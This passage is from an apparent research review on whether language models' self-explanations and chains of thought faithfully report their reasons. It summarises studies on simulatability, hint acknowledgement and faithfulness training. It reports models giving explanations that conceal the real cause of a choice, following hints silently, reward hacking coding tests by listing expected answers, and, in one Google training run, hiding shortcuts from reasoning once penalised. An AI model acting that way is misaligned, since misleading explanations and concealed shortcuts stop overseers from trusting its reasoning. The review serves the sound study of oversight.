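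Their main argument is right that matching outputs do not prove a shared internal process. But many self-explanations make claims about behaviour, and outputs can show whether those claims are true. If an explanation says that gender made no difference, and swapping the genders reverses the choice, the explanation is false whatever happened inside the model. The argument is stronger for claims about the process itself, such as "I checked the first bureau's report before the second", which no comparison of outputs could confirm.

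Looking inside the model does not automatically solve the problem either. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that researchers can treat as concepts. They had five open models answer four sets of questions, both directly and with a chain of thought, and identified the concepts that were active in both cases. They then removed these shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

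Removing the shared concepts had a much larger effect than removing randomly chosen ones, but the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. A question with above-median overlap was only 8% more likely than usual to have an above-median effect. Internal similarity can therefore be as weak a sign of faithfulness as matching outputs unless researchers also intervene. Some of the shared concepts that mattered most never appeared in the written reasoning.

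### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues take a more practical approach. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They test this as follows:

1. A model answers a question about a record, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose another real record that differs from the first in at most two features.
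3. A second model predicts the first model's answer for the new record, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

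For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A negative value means the explanations mislead on average.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using five predictor models and 7,000 pairs of records from seven datasets. Explanations improved predictions for every model. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models, so the best model's explanations removed about a third of the prediction errors. Larger models did better within the open Qwen 3 family, but proprietary models showed no clear trend. The average NSG also varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

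Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were 35.6% and 34.9%, respectively.

Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and about 6% to 9% for the leading companies' models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

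Few of the features most associated with misleading explanations were protected characteristics. In predictions of income, for example, they were education and occupation, while sex, race and age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used relevant information, rather than hiding a social bias. Their data fit that view, but Matton and colleagues used questions designed to bring out bias and found that explanations hid it, so whether explanations hide bias probably depends on the task.

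### Whether a useful explanation has to be true

As with AXE, an explanation can help to predict a decision without naming its cause. Suppose the lender's language model denies loans because of postcode, but its explanations cite missed payments. If almost everyone in the affected postcode has missed payments, comparison records will often differ in both features at once. The false explanation will then help to predict correctly that the decision changes, which raises the NSG. A record that differed only in postcode would expose the error, but such records would be rare. Mayne and colleagues use real records to avoid unrealistic inputs, so they may not be able to separate causes that usually occur together.

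A true explanation can also leave the NSG unchanged. If a predictor would have guessed that missed payments matter, being told so does not improve its accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues partly address this problem by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation were equally helpful, the replacement would make no difference. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

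| Model family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% as much gain, so most of the benefit does not depend on self-knowledge.

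The remaining difference may also have other causes. Most of the models could draw on reasoning they had already written, though Gemma 3, which writes none, still had a small advantage. A model's wording might also reveal that it is generally strict or lenient, which would help a predictor without describing the cause of the decision. The difference is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about the particular model, but weaker evidence that they report its reasons correctly. The difference is compatible with the earlier result that models trained on planted preferences could report them moderately well.

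### Training models to explain themselves

Nobody has a set of true explanations to train models on, so researchers have to use a test instead. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) hid each word of a text in turn to find the one whose absence most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They then trained the model to name that word when asked for the most important one. An explanation passed their test if hiding the named word changed the answer.

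For the smaller of two models, training raised the pass rate on the sentiment of short messages from 12% to 30%. This is close to the rate for the words chosen for training, which changed the answer in only 34% of cases because most answers did not depend on a single word. Training on one style of explanation, such as naming words, also improved others, such as rewriting the text to reverse the answer. But the training examples and the tests both relied on changing words, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of reasons.

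Cheah and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In one of their examples, a question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and asks why. Adding the word "secretly" might change the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model got a reward if its explanation mentioned an added word that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. The researchers used equal numbers of the two kinds of case, so a model that mentioned every added word would get a reward only half the time.

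The measure of success was the correlation between whether an added word influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. After training, this correlation was 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B, compared with near zero before. If a model mentioned the added word in half of all cases, a correlation of 0.536 would mean that it was correct in about 77% of cases. Models trained only to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had influenced them learned to answer well, but still failed to mention the word in their explanations.

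Training on added words did little to improve explanations of answers swayed by a user's opinion. The correlation was 0.178 for Llama, and Qwen showed no transfer. The reward also relied on a record, made before training, of which words changed the model's answer. The researchers did not update this record as the model changed, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards it rather than from more accurate explanations.

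Jia and colleagues kept the same reward but changed how the model learns from it. In their most successful method, only the written reasoning directly shapes the update, which discourages the model from going straight from the question to the answer. On arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, ordinary training taught a small model to follow the hint but seldom mention it. The new method made the model mention the hint much more often. In a programming task, models learned to pass the visible tests by listing the expected answers instead of fixing the code. The new method did not stop this, but the models' reasoning usually revealed it.

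The effect carried over to a model trained on mathematics without any hints. When the researchers later added wrong hints, this model followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model did, but its reasoning contained some trace of the hint in about 90% of those cases. Such traces became less common as ordinary training went on. Part of this difference could be superficial, because in the arithmetic task, for example, a "mention" only meant that the hinted number appeared, and reasoning that leads to that number will often contain it anyway. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the number in either the question or the reasoning. With ordinary training, the answer increasingly followed the question, but with the new method, the reasoning influenced the answer at least as much as the question did.

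### When one measure improves and another does not

Before training, Jia and colleagues checked their metrics against the hint results for Qwen and DeepSeek. Since Qwen had acknowledged the hint more often, a good metric should have rated it as more faithful. Most of those they report did. The exception was KL-Nec, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers change when the model can no longer see its own reasoning:

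$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the answer, $P$ is the question with its hint, and $C$ is the chain of thought. A high value should mean that the model relies on its reasoning. The two models' values differed clearly, but Qwen's was lower when it should have been higher. Jia and colleagues conclude that the metric is biased and unreliable on its own.

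Another explanation is that the metric and the reference measured different things. The check used only questions on which the hint had changed the answer. Without access to its reasoning, a model can still use the hint to give the hinted answer. Qwen's reasoning could have been accurate about the hint without being necessary for the answer, in which case KL-Nec was correct. Two models are too few to establish which explanation is right, but the check does show that a statistically significant difference between models can be misleading if nobody knows which direction to expect.

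Sun and colleagues studied whether training a model to do well on one test improves its results on others. They had three open models write several chains of thought for each question, scored the chains with one test, and trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring ones. They then ran the remaining tests on the trained models.

| Trained on | Then tested on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
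| One test that alters the reasoning | The other three such tests | 96 of 144 |
| One test that alters the reasoning | The parameter test | 40 of 48 |
| The parameter test | The four alteration tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

If training on one test had no effect on the others, about half of the cases would improve by chance. The gains that carry over are small, averaging 0.013 or 0.020 depending on the training method, on scores that mostly range from −1 to 1. Sun and colleagues recommend the parameter test as the more reliable target for training. The counts support this only weakly, since transfer from the parameter test (85%) was hardly more common than transfer to it (83%).

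Training a model on one test can worsen its score on another. Training on adding mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a model scores well on paraphrasing by keeping its answer when the reasoning changes, but scores well on the other three tests by changing its answer. A developer who reported only one of these scores could therefore claim progress in faithfulness when another test would show a decline. There is also evidence that none of these metrics reliably identifies the right explanation in cases with a planted cause, which is another reason not to train on just one.

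### A penalty that made shortcuts less visible

Training can also make explanations less accurate by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. The shortcuts were reward hacks, which earn a reward in training without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

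| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model did not take fewer of them. If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop would then be mostly because the model wrote less about each shortcut it mentioned, not because it mentioned far fewer.

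Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

Besides direct pressure on the text, models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning may be a risk. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. A model that has it could leave out a cause without changing how it decides. Someone who counted only the mentions of shortcuts in Google's run would have recorded an improvement, and would have had to inspect the solutions to learn that it was false.
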